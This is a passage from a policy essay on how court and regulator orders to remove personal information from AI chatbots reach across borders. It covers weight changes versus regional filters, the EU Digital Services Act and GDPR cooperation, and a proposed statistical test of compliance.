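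Regional removal is only a partial answer, because it keeps the story from the minister's voters, who most need it. Under the 2021 guidelines, a platform need not restrict content even locally if the reason for the request is clearly contrary to international human rights standards. A company that refuses on this ground may be fined or blocked, and some companies would rather comply.

The 2022 brief also reports an argument for treating orders from public authorities more strictly than orders in disputes between individuals, because a state is not supposed to govern matters in another state. Stricter treatment would limit a censor's order, but a minister could easily evade it by suing for defamation as a private person and asking the court for a worldwide injunction.

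### How a regional order becomes a global one

An order that covers only France can still remove information for people in Japan if the company changes the weights it uses in both countries to avoid the expense of running a second set. No court has decided that people in Japan should lose the information, and nobody has consulted them.

Filters and company rules can also extend a removal beyond the country where someone sought it. OpenAI blocked Brian Hood's name for Americans after a complaint from Australia. According to the 2022 brief, most restrictions on online content rest on companies' own terms of service. Content that breaks a country's law often breaks those terms too, and a company that removes it for breaking its terms usually removes it everywhere. Smaller companies may have less choice. Many online intermediaries cannot restrict content by country, according to the brief, and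 can only leave it up or take it down.

The losses also add up. Suppose 20 countries each order the removal of 500 facts, with no overlap between countries. Users in each country lose access to 500 facts if the company filters by country, but users everywhere lose access to 10,000 if it alters the shared weights for every order.

Google's delisting figures give some idea of how many requests a popular AI service might receive. In roughly the first five years of delisting, people in France asked Google to delist more than 670,000 web addresses, and Google delisted 49.4 per cent of them, or about 331,000. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute cites these figures in a note on the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Many such requests would concern facts too obscure for a model to have memorised, but a model could still lose a great deal if its developer handled them by changing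 the weights.

Countries would also have unequal influence, because a company has more reason to obey a country with a large market than one with a small market. The shared model would gradually reflect the laws of the largest markets and of the country where the developer is based, whose government can put the most direct pressure on the developer. The 2022 brief argues that incorporating a company in a country should not entitle that country to impose its law on lawful content elsewhere, but this principle has no enforcement mechanism.

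The company usually makes the choice, and users abroad bear the consequences. They are not parties to the case and may never notice that information is missing, because a model that has lost a fact looks much like one that never learned it. The claimant may also receive more protection than any court decided to give him. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Geographic Scope of Content Restrictions* (2020), an earlier brief, proposed that both authorities and companies should "preserve the broadest availability of legitimate content". On that principle, a company that could filter answers in France should not change the weights for everyone just to save money. American officials have warned companies against much the same thing.

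If a company can comply with an order only by changing the model's weights for everyone, the court is in effect ordering global removal and should justify it, even if the order says "in France". Before making the order final, the court could ask the company how it intends to comply. If a filter would be enough but the company still chooses to change the weights, the company should disclose this. It could publish yearly totals by country and type of law, since a notice about each change might draw attention to the person the order protects.

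### Clearer orders and notice of foreign law

Under Recital 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022), an order against illegal content should state its territorial scope clearly. In cross-border cases, the order should in principle apply only in the country that issued it, unless the content is illegal directly under EU law or the rights at stake require a wider scope. The authority must take comity into account. By analogy, a French order based on the GDPR could cover the whole EU, while one based on French defamation law would normally cover only France.

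A recital guides how courts read a law but does not impose a duty. Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, has more force and limits an order's territorial scope to what is strictly necessary. But according to another recital, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, the Act does not regulate orders' territorial scope or cross-border enforcement. It sets the minimum conditions an order must meet before a company has to tell the authority how it responded. The Act applies to intermediaries, and a chatbot that writes its own answers may not count as one.

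No known law requires an order to specify whether it applies to the weights, the filter, the search component or the training data, but a court could specify this without new legislation. For the Lyon man, it might order the company to stop revealing the conviction to users in the EU within 30 days, in its own apps and in products that use its API. The order could also require the company to leave the trial reports out of its next training run, and state that the existing weights may remain unchanged. With an order this specific, the company would know what to do and the court would understand that the next model might omit the conviction for users everywhere.

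The 2021 guidelines list what a notice to a platform should contain, such as its country of origin, its legal basis and the action it requests. Notices would be more useful if they also stated their territorial scope and which part of the system to change.

Courts also need to know when a wide order would conflict with foreign law. The same guidelines advise decision-makers to find out where the platform, its main audiences and the user who posted the content are. The stronger the connection to countries whose law might protect the content, the more cautious the decision-maker should be. A court could give the company a fixed period to identify a specific foreign law that a worldwide order would breach, and could narrow the order if the company identified one. In *Equustek*, the Supreme Court of Canada left Google free to return with such evidence. There is still no known international procedure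 for giving such notice.

This approach favours the side with more money. X could pay for an expert on American law, while TR had no lawyer. A company also has no duty to speak for readers abroad, and may exaggerate a conflict to avoid work. Courts could partly correct these problems by asking an authority in the other country for its view.

### Cooperation between authorities

Joint decisions already work within the EU. If the Lyon man complained to the CNIL about a company with its main European office in Dublin, Ireland's authority would normally lead the case and draft a decision, and the CNIL could object to the draft. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that this procedure has produced more than 500 final decisions on erasure, more than on any other subject. None is known to concern a language model's weights.

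The procedure has a reputation for delay. The EU adopted a regulation to speed it up, which was published in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025 (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*). The regulation sets common rules and deadlines, but only for cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (Matheson, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*), so it would not cover a complaint made in December 2026. Joint decisions also apply only within the EU, and a company without an establishment there has no lead authority, so several national authorities may deal with it separately.

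Outside the EU, cooperation consists mostly of statements and shared information. The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of data protection authorities, adopted three resolutions in 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) notes that all three promote cooperation. The Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) deals with AI training. Australia's authority submitted it, and the authorities of Italy, Canada and New Zealand were among the co-sponsors. According to PrivCom, Bermuda's authority, the resolution calls for stronger cross-border enforcement to oversee global AI systems.

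The signatories of the 2026 statement on imagery say they aim to share information about enforcement, policy and education where their laws allow it. These texts don't bind courts or companies, but they could help a French regulator learn that its Canadian counterpart was investigating the same model, so that the two could avoid contradictory demands. Captain Compliance's *Global Privacy Assembly* reports that the assembly's 2026 conference is due to be held in Dubai in December.

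The European Data Protection Board has also looked outside privacy law for ways to cooperate on enforcement. Kastlova's *Report on International Data Protection Enforcement Cooperation*, commissioned by the Board and completed in September 2025, examines how the Board's members work with authorities in countries whose data protection the EU considers adequate. It draws lessons from consumer protection and competition law, and its proposals are only recommendations.

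The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network has done more detailed work on territorial scope than these bodies, but it may no longer be very active. The latest news item on its website in January 2026 was from September 2023, so someone else may have to adapt its proposals to AI models.

### A shared test of compliance

Even if two authorities agreed on the scope of an order, they might disagree about whether the company had obeyed it. A common test would help, and European authorities have already used a common questionnaire. In 2025, 32 of them used it to study how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations replied. The EDPB reports that some relied on ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion, and that organisations had trouble erasing data from back-ups.

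AI companies could have both problems, because unlearning may suppress a fact without erasing it, and a company may keep the old weights in case the new ones fail. The board says it may consider guidance on back-ups. But the questionnaire asked organisations to describe what they do, and there is no known shared test that involves querying the models directly.

Such a test could start with a few thousand prompts about the Lyon man, in several languages and scripts, some naming him and some describing the trial. Testers would send them through the company's apps and its API from inside and outside the EU. If *n* independent prompts produce no disclosure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of disclosure is below roughly

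3 / *n*

So 3,000 clean answers would put the rate below about 0.1 per cent. That figure covers only the kinds of prompts in the test, and a determined user might still find wording that nobody tried. Variations on one question are also not fully independent.

For a regional order, testers should also check that users outside the region can still get the information. If the chatbot conceals the conviction in Lyon but reveals it in Montreal, the company has complied with the order. If it conceals the conviction in both places, the company may have applied a regional order globally, or the model might already have been giving the wrong answer in Montreal before the order. To tell the difference, testers would need to have run the same prompts before the company made any change.

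Authorities would have to keep some of the test prompts secret, or a company could block those exact prompts and leave others unblocked. They would also have to protect the shared list of prompts, because a list about people's erased convictions would be a new record of what those people wanted removed.
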